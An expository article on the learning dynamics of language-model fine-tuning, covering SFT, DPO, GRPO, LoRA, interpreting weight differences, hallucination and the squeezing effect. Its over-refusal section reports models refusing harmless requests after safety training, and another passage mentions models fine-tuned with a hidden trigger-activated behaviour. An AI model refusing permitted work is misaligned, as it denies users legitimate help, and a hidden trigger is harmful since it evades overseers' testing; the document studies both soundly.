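# Learning dynamics of language model fine-tuning and the interpretation of weight updates

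## Fine-tuning and two ways to explain what it changed

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to add specialist knowledge, or to change how a model responds to certain requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, often thousands. The new weights are usually close to the original ones, but the model may behave quite differently.

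Researchers have two ways to explain what fine-tuning changed. Some follow the training steps and work out how each one changed the model's predictions. This is the study of learning dynamics, and *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, by Ren and Sutherland, describes it as how learning specific training examples influences a model's predictions on other examples. Others compare the finished weights with the original ones and try to split the difference into parts that a person can understand. Most experiments of either kind use open models with up to about 32 billion parameters (weights), so their results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

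### From text to a training step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any given context it computes one number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three doesn't change the probabilities. Because probabilities sum to one, a training step that raises one token's probability must lower at least one other's.

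The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. A hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each give about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with log-probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied. The same hundred-token answer has a log-probability of about −10.5.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the predictions fit the target. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one token is minus the log-probability of the correct token (1.41 in the example above, if the second token is the correct one). The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

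θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples, and developers mostly train language models with Adam, an optimizer that replaces the raw gradient with a running average and rescales it separately for each weight. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training.

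Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in their loss. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts x with given answers y, and its loss is

L = −Σₖ log P(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

so each token of the answer counts, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Every term pushes a given answer up.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Its loss falls as the gap in log-probability between them widens in favor of the preferred answer, relative to the same gap in a frozen copy of the starting model. The gradient therefore has one part that pushes the preferred answer's probability up and another that pushes the rejected answer's down.

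Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no written answers. The model generates several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or running tests on the code. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, compares each attempt's score with the average score in its group.

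*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) treats SFT, DPO and GRPO within one framework, which is possible because all three move the weights along gradients of log-probabilities. They differ in which answers' probabilities they raise or lower, how strongly they do so, and whether those answers come from a fixed dataset or from the model itself.

### Where the weights sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the computation in terms of a residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. With h for the stream and l for the layer number, and leaving out some rescaling operations, one layer computes

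h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)
hₗ = h′ₗ + MLP(h′ₗ)

The attention part moves information between token positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits.

Each component only adds to the stream, so the state at any layer is the initial token vector plus everything the components have added so far. We can therefore credit parts of a result to particular components, but the components still depend on each other. If fine-tuning changes a matrix in layer 5, the output of layer 5 changes, and every later layer receives a different input, even if its own weights stayed the same.

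A model's activations are the vectors and other intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Because activations depend on the text, a difference in activations between two models has to be stated along with the text that produced it. The difference between their weights is the same for every text, since weights don't change with the input.

Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. A cheaper and very common method is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes an original matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns and trains an addition to it:

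W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The constant α scales the addition. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a task requires has low rank. They report that a rank of one or two can be enough on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

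Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original. The developer chooses r, and the adapter's weight difference can have rank r at most, so its low rank does not in itself reveal anything about the task. Likewise, Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices in their experiments and froze the MLPs, so the weight difference in the MLPs is exactly zero, whatever the training data contained.

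### The weight difference as a sum of steps

Let θ₀ be the original weights and θₙ the weights after n steps. Then

θₙ − θ₀ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₁) + … + (θₙ − θₙ₋₁)

The intermediate weights cancel, so the identity is exact for any loss and any optimizer. Each bracket is −η times a gradient for plain gradient descent, or Adam's update at that step if Adam is used. Summing the changes to a single matrix gives its weight difference ΔW. For an adapter, the steps change B and A rather than the full matrix, but the successive changes in (α/r)BA still add up to ΔW.

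A similar identity holds for outputs. If f(x, θ) is the model's output on a text x, say its logits, the total change in f is the sum of the changes at each step. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, uses both identities on recorded training runs and connects them with a first-order approximation:

f(x, θₜ₊₁) − f(x, θₜ) ≈ J(x, θₜ) (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and it depends on the current weights. If J stayed constant throughout fine-tuning, one could factor it out of the sum, and the total change in output would be roughly J(x, θ₀) times the weight difference, regardless of the order of the steps. If J changes during training, the same weight change can affect the outputs differently early and late in training.

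The final weights determine the final outputs regardless of the path training took, and Honarvar states explicitly that path dependence in this sense does not give one endpoint several outputs. But the final weights do not record the steps that produced them. For example, a weight that rises by 3 and then falls by 2 ends at the same value as if it had risen once by 1, though the first history contains two opposing influences and the second only one.

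Nothing is lost when the sum has a single term. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) show that after one epoch (one pass through the data) of full-batch gradient descent, the weight difference is exactly −η∇L(θ₀), because a full-batch epoch is one step. Their measurements are more informative. On some image tasks, the gradients of the first five epochs kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient of the first, so the later steps pointed in much the same direction as the early ones. They worked with vision benchmarks, and their exact results do not cover Adam.

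A dynamical account uses θ₀, the training batches in order, the loss and the optimizer to explain the change in output on x as a sum of contributions from individual steps and the examples behind them. A static account uses only θ₀ and θₙ, without the training data or any weights in between. It can include running both models on any text, comparing their logits or activations, and splitting ΔW into parts.

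*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a task that is the purest form of a static account, which is to answer a question about how a model and a fine-tuned version of it differ, given both models. *Diff Mining* (2026) is a simpler example. It runs both models on the same texts and ranks tokens by how often their logits are among those that changed most. Honarvar's own method falls between the definitions, because it uses the recorded steps but does not trace them to training examples.

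Researchers disagree about which account deserves more effort. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that explaining why it developed a behaviour is a greater achievement than explaining why the finished model gave some output. An account of the process could also apply to every model the process produces, rather than to one set of weights. In practice, however, fine-tuning datasets are often unpublished or too large to study directly, as Goel and colleagues point out. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually has only the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot give a dynamical account.

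### Four questions about a fine-tuned model

Much of the apparent disagreement goes away once it is clear what an explanation is supposed to explain.

In principle, anyone with the original and fine-tuned models can find out how behaviour changed by running them side by side, but it is hard to choose the right prompts. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models to bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the message opened with a particular code. A tester who never types the code sees an ordinary assistant. A tester who knew the training data would discover the hidden behaviour at once, and one who could interpret the weights well might discover it too.

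The static account can show more directly where the weights changed, because ΔW is available for each matrix and tools such as singular value decomposition can break each matrix into simple directions. But the largest change may not be the one that matters. In the runs that Honarvar analysed, a few directions of movement accounted for most of the change in output, and they were not necessarily the directions in which the weights had moved furthest.

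The weight difference alone cannot show which data and which steps caused the change, because different sets of updates can add up to the same difference. With a static account, one can at best guess at the data from the traces they left. Even with a full record of training, the question can mean two things. Researchers use "data attribution" for both what would happen on average if one retrained with different data and how each example affected this particular run, and Biderman and colleagues distinguish the two. The answers can differ because examples that come late in training tend to have more influence.

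A dynamical account is also better suited to predicting what further training would do, because it includes a rule for how a step on one example changes the prediction on another. This rule, the per-step influence, applies to θₙ as well as to θ₀, and a list of the parts of ΔW doesn't include it. The next step depends only on the current weights, the next batch and the optimizer's running averages, so the prediction doesn't require the earlier history if these are known.

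### Three tests for an explanation

Either kind of explanation can sound convincing but be wrong. Three tests help detect such errors, and each catches some that another would miss.

The simplest test of an account is whether it predicts behaviour that its author has not yet looked at. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it. A dynamical account can be used to make predictions before the training run has finished, when it is harder to tailor them to the result. Even accurate predictions do not prove understanding, because, as Biderman and colleagues note, a curve fitted to past runs may forecast a property well without explaining what drives it.

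A second test is reconstruction: keep only the parts that the account singles out, and see how much of the change in outputs comes back. The 2025 paper *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* does this by building the difference between a base and a fine-tuned model out of interpretable components, then measuring how much of the fine-tuned model's performance they recover. For numerical outputs one can use

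R² = 1 − ‖ŝ − s‖² / ‖s − s̄‖²

where s is the actual change, ŝ the reconstructed one and s̄ the average of the entries of s. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and a value below 0 means that the reconstruction did worse than the constant s̄. The number of parts matters a great deal, because all the parts of a weight difference together reproduce the fine-tuned model trivially. A good score is informative when the parts are few and when equally many random directions do much worse, a comparison that Honarvar includes.

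The remaining test is intervention. If an account attributes a behaviour to one component of the weight difference, removing that component should weaken the behaviour, and adding it alone to the original model should produce at least some of it. Other behaviours should stay roughly the same. Barez and colleagues call these properties necessity, sufficiency and specificity, and recommend comparing the effects of removal and isolation with those of random components of the same size. A dynamical account is more naturally tested by retraining the model without the examples thought to cause the behaviour, or with the movement thought to be important blocked. Honarvar blocked movement in small transformers that had to recall which token had followed an earlier occurrence of a marker. Suppressing the leading directions of movement during training lowered accuracy on unseen sequences, while suppressing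 control directions of matched size did not.

A component that passes an intervention test may have a real causal effect on a behaviour without being the only one responsible, because networks often have several routes to the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. A single direction in the activations can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that also produce refusals may remain unidentified.

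## How training on one example changes the answer to another

A language model uses the same weights for every text, so a training step on one example also changes its predictions on others. Ren and Sutherland (ICLR 2025) derived an approximate formula for this effect. It multiplies three factors: how wrong the model was on the training example, how strongly the weights link that example to the other one, and a correction for the fact that probabilities must sum to one. Ren's doctoral thesis gives the fullest derivation.

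### The three factors

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to V possible labels, as a language model does over its vocabulary when predicting the next token. After one training step on an example xᵤ, the model's log-probabilities on another example xₒ change. Let Δ(xₒ) be the list of these V changes.

The weights affect the log-probabilities only through the logits, so the chain rule splits the first-order change into two derivatives:

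Δ(xₒ) ≈ A(xₒ) J(xₒ) (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

J(xₒ) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and A(xₒ) the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the logits. The loss on xᵤ also depends on the weights only through the logits. One step of plain gradient descent on xᵤ therefore changes the weights by

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −η J(xᵤ)ᵀ G(xᵤ)

where G(xᵤ) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Putting the two together gives

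Δ(xₒ) ≈ −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ), with K(xₒ, xᵤ) = J(xₒ) J(xᵤ)ᵀ

G is the gap between prediction and target. With cross-entropy loss it equals p(xᵤ) − e, where e has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other. The gap is large when the model gives most of the probability to a wrong label and close to zero when it gives nearly all of it to the correct one. Training on an example that the model has already learned well therefore has little effect on its answers to other examples.

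K is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or tangent kernel for short, a V × V matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the gradient of logit i on xₒ and the gradient of logit j on xᵤ, both taken with respect to the weights. If the entry is positive, a step that raises logit j on the training example also raises logit i on the observed one. If it is zero, the step has no such effect to first order. Researchers often summarize the kernel by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm measures how strongly training on one example affects the other, but not whether it makes a particular answer more or less likely.

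Ren illustrates the kernel with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network gave the label "4" a higher probability on an image of a 9, which looks similar. Its predictions on an image of a 0 hardly changed.

The matrix A comes from the softmax. Since log pᵢ equals zᵢ minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), its derivative with respect to zⱼ is 1 − pⱼ when i and j are the same label and −pⱼ when they differ. Multiplying by A therefore subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities on xₒ, from each logit change. A label becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than this average.

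The formula leaves out terms of order η²‖J(xᵤ)‖²‖G(xᵤ)‖², where ‖J(xᵤ)‖ is the largest factor by which J(xᵤ) can stretch a vector. Halving the learning rate η therefore halves the main term but cuts the omitted terms to a quarter. The length of G never exceeds √2 for a single token, and Ren notes that J also stays bounded in practice, because training doesn't diverge and developers commonly cap the length of the gradient.

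Small errors can still add up over thousands of steps, and Ren claims only that the first-order term dominates over one step or a short run. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam's rescaling would enter between J(xₒ) and J(xᵤ)ᵀ, and its running average would carry the influence of earlier examples into the current step. Batches are easier to handle because, to first order, the influences of their examples add up.

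### A three-token example

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with current probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let the second token be the target. The gap is

G = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.5, −0.7, 0.2)

To keep the kernel simple, suppose that we observe the training example itself and that the model's only weights are its three logits. K is then the identity matrix. With η = 0.1, the logits change by (−0.05, +0.07, −0.02). Their weighted average is 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.2 × (−0.02) = −0.008, and subtracting it from each gives

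Δ ≈ (−0.042, +0.078, −0.012)

Applying softmax to the new logits gives the exact changes, which are about (−0.043, +0.077, −0.013). The formula is off by roughly 0.0014 for each token. With η = 1, the error would be about 0.15, or a hundred times as large, as expected for a term that grows with η².

In a real network the logits share weights, so the kernel also has nonzero entries off the diagonal. Suppose tokens 2 and 3 are near-synonyms, and the two entries that link them are 0.5. The same step now changes the log-probabilities by about (−0.046, +0.064, +0.019). Token 3 becomes more probable even though it isn't the target and its own entry in G pushes it down.

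Token 3 rises only at first. If the model keeps training on the example and the kernel stays the same, the probabilities eventually reach about (0.08, 0.80, 0.12). One more step from there changes the log-probabilities by about (−0.018, +0.004, −0.012), so token 3 is now falling. The gap on token 2 has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.2, so it raises token 3's logit less than before. A token's log-probability rises only if its logit change exceeds the probability-weighted average change. Token 2 is still gaining and holds most of the probability, so it largely determines that average.

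Similar reversals occur when the competing influences come from different examples. Ren trained a small network on synthetic data with three classes and tracked its prediction for an example that had a misleading label and lay close to the center of another class. At first the prediction moved towards the class of the example's neighbors, because training on them also changed the prediction for this example. Once the network had learned the neighbors, the gaps between its predictions and their labels were small, so training on them had little further effect. Training on the example itself then had the larger effect and moved the prediction towards its own label.

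### From one token to a whole answer

The prediction for each token in an answer depends on the tokens before it. Standard fine-tuning uses teacher forcing, which takes those earlier tokens from the dataset's answer rather than from the model's own output. They therefore stay the same as the model trains, and the formula does not have to account for changes in them. Fine-tuning also uses a causal mask, which prevents each position from using later tokens. This lets the model process the prompt and the complete answer in one pass while still predicting each token only from what precedes it.

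Ren therefore joins the prompt and the answer into a single input χ = [x, y], and treats an answer of L tokens as L labels that the model predicts together. The change at the m-th token of the observed answer is

Δₘ(χₒ) ≈ −η Σₗ Aₘ(χₒ) Kₘₗ(χₒ, χᵤ) Gₗ(χᵤ)

where l runs over the tokens of the trained answer. Each trained token contributes to the change at each observed token. The neglected terms are again of order η², as long as the gradients of the logits stay bounded. To get the change in log-probability of the observed answer as a whole, one picks out the entry for the token that occurs at each position and adds these up.

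Because χ includes the answer, the same analysis describes how learning one answer to a prompt changes the probability of a different answer to that prompt. Both answers have the same context at the first token, so if they start with different tokens, raising the probability of one leaves less for the other. After that their contexts differ, and the kernel determines how strongly training on one affects the other.

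Nobody can compute the full kernel for a real model. For two answers of 100 tokens each and a vocabulary of 50,000, it has 25 trillion entries, each an inner product over all the weights, so researchers have to approximate it or look for its effects indirectly.

Teacher forcing also limits the formula to describing how the probability of a fixed text changes, whereas a model in use continues from tokens it has generated itself. An answer can become much more probable and still be so unlikely that the model never produces it.

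### What happens to other answers during supervised fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland looked for the predicted effects by tracking selected answers throughout supervised fine-tuning. They drew 5,000 random training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, and trained on each prompt with its preferred answer. They used two families of open models, Pythia (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion and 1.8 billion).

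They then took 500 of the training prompts and paired each with 14 types of answer, some sensible, some irrelevant and some ungrammatical. They tracked the average log-probability of each type during training.

| Answer paired with a training prompt | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer, which the model trains on | Rises throughout |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred answer | Rises, then falls |
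| A preferred answer from the test set, written for another prompt | Rises, then falls |
| An unrelated sentence by ChatGPT | Rises, then falls, usually sooner |
| The preferred answer to another training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| The preferred answer with its words shuffled, or random words | Falls steadily |

Ren explains the rise and fall of the rephrasings the same way as the behavior of token 3 above. Early on, the gap on the preferred answer is large, and training on that answer also raises the probability of similar ones. As the model learns the preferred answer, the gap closes and this effect weakens, until similar answers lose more probability to the preferred answer than they gain from resembling it. Shuffled or random words resemble the preferred answer too little to benefit, so their probability only falls.

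Comparing test-set answers with unrelated sentences is a finer check. Both are grammatical, and neither addresses the prompt, but the test-set answers come from the same source as the training answers and share their helpful tone. Training should therefore raise their probability more strongly, and that probability should start falling later. Ren compared these turning points across models and largely found this pattern.

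Early in supervised fine-tuning, training on a preferred answer also raises the probability of similar answers, whether or not they share the qualities that made people prefer the original. Ren suggests this is one reason why supervised fine-tuning alone may not be enough to align a model with human preferences.

The experiments support the general picture of a pull that fades and a push that remains, but they do not test the formula's numbers. The curves have the expected shapes, and Ren reports that they were consistent across models from 410 million to about 3 billion parameters. However, the size of the kernel is judged by how similar two answers look in meaning and wording, so if a curve had bent the wrong way, one could have blamed a wrong guess about similarity.

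### A proposed explanation of some hallucinations

The preferred answers to other training prompts fit the question no better than a test-set answer does, yet their probability keeps rising until the end of training. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why fine-tuning might make a model more likely to hallucinate, that is, to state false or invented things with confidence. They suggest that the model may answer question A with phrases or facts it learned for question B.

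1. The fine-tuning data contain question B with its answer b, and the model trains on the pair repeatedly.
2. The pairing of question A with answer b has the same answer text as that training example, so the kernel that links them is large, and larger still if A and B are on similar topics. Each step on B therefore also makes b more probable as an answer to A.
3. This pull is strong enough to outweigh the push from training on A's own answer, so b keeps gaining probability as an answer to A.
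4. When someone asks question A, the model then sometimes uses material from b.

The first step holds for any fine-tuning run with several epochs. The probing curves support the third step quite well, and the test-set answers are a useful control for it. Like b, they are good answers to some other question, but the model never trained on them, and their curves eventually fall. So training on b itself seems to keep its curve rising.

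The evidence for the second step is weaker because it again relies on an assumed kernel. Ren expects the effect to be stronger when the two questions are alike, but the published curve averages over 500 prompts without separating similar pairs from dissimilar ones.

The probing experiments don't test the last step, which the account needs in order to explain hallucination. They measure the probability of complete answers that the researchers supplied, not what the model writes. If the log-probability of a long answer rises from −300 to −200, the model will still practically never write it in full. Individual phrases could become likely enough to appear, but the curves don't show that. Ren and Sutherland call the explanation hypothetical. Ren also limits it to one type of hallucination and offers no firm advice on preventing it.

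Ren describes a model that, when asked for Python code to compute an F1 score, imports a function called "fscore" that doesn't exist in the library. The word may have come from forum posts that discuss the F1 score informally. This is a good example of a model reusing text in the wrong context, but it doesn't show one fine-tuning example leaking into the answer to another, because it belongs to a category of hallucinations that originate in pretraining data.

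*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) contains evidence closer to the missing step. It presents cases in which fine-tuned models inserted wrong tokens from fine-tuning answers that involved concepts similar to those in the question. Human annotators reworded the questions to see whether the models would stop borrowing. In one case, the model answered correctly after "creation" was changed to wording that included "credited". The borrowing also occurred in summarization and coding tasks. These are selected examples and don't measure how often borrowing happens, but they concern text that models actually produced, and the rewording is a small experiment in changing the similarity between questions.

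*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) offers another explanation, based on fine-tuning examples that ask for things the model didn't learn in pretraining. The model can't work out the answers, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such examples usually have. When it later meets an unfamiliar question, it guesses an answer of that kind. In the experiments, predictions moved towards the distribution of answers in the unfamiliar training examples as the test questions became less familiar.

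The two explanations make different predictions, though each could be true of different errors. If the model borrows from similar examples, the wrong material should come from training answers on related topics, and removing question B from the data should remove b's phrases from the answers to A. If the model is guessing blindly, the topic should matter much less than whether the question is familiar, and changing the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples should change the errors on unfamiliar questions generally. Retraining with these changes would test the explanations far more directly than tracking log-probabilities.

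### Why models refuse harmless requests

Safety training often causes over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process". Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used the decomposition to explain and reduce over-refusal. They estimated the kernel instead of assuming it, then tried to change it.

In their explanation, a training step that teaches the model to refuse a harmful request also raises the probability of refusing any request that has a large kernel with the harmful one. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3 with 8 billion, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but all three models also refused more than 20% of the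 harmless, dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's probability of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

To make the calculation manageable, Lu and colleagues considered only the first token of the response, which let them use the simple version of the formula, without a sum over positions. They cite earlier evidence that this token largely determines whether the model refuses. The simplification is reasonable for refusals, which tend to have standard openings, but it is not exact, because a response that begins with "I" can be either a refusal or an answer.

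They also restricted the kernel to the most probable tokens and to part of the weights, such as the last few layers. For each token, they computed the gradient of its logit on one prompt, moved the weights very slightly in that direction and in the opposite one, and measured the difference between the resulting logits on the other prompt. This gives one column of the kernel at a time without storing the full matrices of derivatives. To compare results between runs, they divided the norm of the kernel between two prompts by the norm of one prompt's kernel with itself.

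The kernel between 25 harmful and 25 dangerous-sounding prompts was high and stayed fairly stable during safety training. Lu and colleagues concluded that ordinary safety training cannot avoid over-refusal, because it teaches refusals without separating the two kinds of prompt. The section "When fine-tuning is nearly linear in the weights" discusses whether kernels generally stay stable during fine-tuning.

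They therefore added a stage before safety training, in which they trained the model on 250 dangerous-sounding prompts and 500 harmful ones. They used a contrastive loss, which pulls the activations of prompts of the same kind together and pushes those of different kinds apart. They applied the loss at a middle layer and froze the layers after it. The stage took less than a minute of GPU time. For comparison, they tried adding the dangerous-sounding prompts directly to the fine-tuning data.

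The table shows how often each model answered harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a separate set of 1,319 prompts, and how often its responses to harmful prompts were safe.

| Model and training | Harmless requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmless prompts added to the data | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, contrastive stage first | 83% | 81% |
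| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless prompts added to the data | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive stage first | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 59% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmless prompts added to the data | 59% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B, contrastive stage first | 85% | 91% |

The contrastive stage helped all three models and made them only slightly less safe. For the smallest model, Lu and colleagues report 83% in their main results but 93% in two follow-up experiments that appear to use the same setting, so that figure is uncertain. All three models also answered more of the XSTest requests (Qwen2.5-7B rose from 66% to 93%), but the contrastive stage had trained them on those same prompts.

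The improvement had some drawbacks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%. Another model that compared responses chose those of the two larger models over the standard version's only about 46% of the time. With SCANS, a rival method that adjusts activations while the model is running, two of the three models answered slightly more of the OR-Bench requests but gave fewer safe responses.

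This study is a stronger test of the decomposition than the probing curves, because Lu and colleagues identified a quantity that should cause over-refusal, reduced it, and saw over-refusal fall. However, they measured the drop in the kernel on harmless XSTest prompts that had all been used in the contrastive stage. Whether the kernel also fell for new prompts is unknown, although the models did behave better on them. They also compared kernel sizes rather than computing the change in refusal probability that the full formula predicts, so the improvement could also come from other effects of the contrastive stage on the activations.

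They also offer a proof that pushing activations apart must reduce the kernel, but it has a gap. The proof bounds the kernel by the similarity of the activations plus a second term, which grows as the activations move apart. It then drops the second term, and the bound doesn't follow without it. The only remaining evidence for a smaller kernel is the measurements from 25 prompts of each kind.

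## What happens when training pushes an answer down

In supervised fine-tuning, answers lose probability only because others gain it. DPO and GRPO also push some answers down directly, sometimes with unintended results. After prolonged DPO training, for instance, the preferred answer often becomes less likely along with the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland trace this to the softmax and to rejected answers that were already unlikely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) traces it to preferred and rejected answers that are too similar.

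### The negative half of the DPO gradient

Let y⁺ be the preferred answer to a prompt x, y⁻ the rejected one, and P₀ the probability under the frozen starting model. The margin m measures how far training has widened the gap between the two answers:

m = log [P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x)] − log [P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x)]

The DPO loss is

L = −log σ(βm), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Differentiating gives

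∇L = −β(1 − a) [∇log P(y⁺|x) − ∇log P(y⁻|x)], with a = σ(βm)

The minus sign inside the brackets comes from the second term of the margin. A gradient descent step trains on the preferred answer as supervised fine-tuning would, and on the rejected answer with the sign reversed. Both updates are weighted by β(1 − a), which starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows.

The loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's log-probability drops by 10 and the rejected answer's drops by 30, the margin grows by 20 and the loss falls.

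The upward push fades as the preferred answer becomes more likely, as in supervised fine-tuning. When training lowers a token's probability, however, the gap p − e grows, and its length stays between 1 and √2 even when the token is almost impossible. Only the factor 1 − a then weakens the downward push.

### The squeezing effect

To find out where the probability goes, Ren and Sutherland analysed a single negative step in a simple model. The model multiplies a fixed vector by a trainable matrix to get the logits, then applies softmax. A step against token y⁻ changes the logits by

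Δz = η(p − e⁻)

where e⁻ has a 1 for the rejected token and 0 elsewhere, and η includes the squared length of the fixed vector. The rejected token's logit falls. Every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most probable token gets the largest increase.

The table shows what steps of size η = 1 do to a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Step | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
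|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Against token 4 | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Against token 1 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Against token 4 and towards token 2 | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |

The step against token 4 changes the logits by (0.7, 0.2, 0.09, −0.99). Token 1's probability rises by 0.103, although token 4's probability was only 0.010 before the step. Nearly all of the gain comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the step did not target. Their logits also rose, but by much less than token 1's, so their probabilities fell.

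Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In their model, the rejected token always loses probability and the most probable of the other tokens always gains. The remaining tokens may gain or lose probability. They tend to lose more when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected token is less likely.

The effect depends on several conditions:

- The output must come from a softmax. If each token had its own independent yes-or-no output, lowering one logit would not change the other outputs in this model.
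- Some token must already be well ahead. If tokens 1 to 3 had probabilities of 0.33 each, their logits would rise equally and they would share the small gain.
- The rejected token must be unlikely for the damage to be severe. The step against token 1 takes probability from the leader, and all three other tokens gain.

Rejected answers from a fixed dataset written by people or other models are often unlikely under the model being trained. Answers sampled from the current model consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this difference is one reason why DPO often works better with fresh samples from the model. Ren similarly interprets self-play fine-tuning, a DPO variant that uses the model's own outputs as the rejected answers.

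DPO pairs each negative step with a positive one. If both apply to the same context, the p terms cancel and only two logits move, as in the last row of the table. The leading token then loses probability. Ren accepts this objection, which he credits to Razin and colleagues, but points out that two answers share a context only until they first differ. If one answer begins "I think" and the other "I don't", the model predicts what follows from different texts, so the cancellation is incomplete.

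He tested this in a simulation with 16 tokens, in which each prediction depended only on the previous token and the training sequences were random. Training on positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Adding equally strong negative steps on other random sequences made the predictions more peaked. The data had no pattern to learn, so the peaks came from the training procedure.

### Preferred answers lose probability too

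Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on the same datasets and models as in their supervised experiments and again tracked many answers to 500 training prompts. All of these answers became less likely, including the preferred ones. The margin between preferred and rejected answers still grew, because the likelihood of the rejected ones fell faster.

The answers fell in an order consistent with the per-step formula. The preferred answer, which training pushed up directly, fell most slowly, followed by ChatGPT's rephrasings of it, then rephrasings of the rejected answer, and finally the rejected answer, which fell fastest. The model never trained on any of the rephrasings, so the difference between the two sets probably came from their similarity to the training answers.

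To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probabilities of the model's most probable next token at each position of the preferred answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answer from −130 to −90. The most probable tokens may not form a readable sentence, and the model might not write them in sequence. The rise shows that predictions became more concentrated on their leading tokens, as expected from the squeezing effect, but other causes of overconfidence could also produce it.

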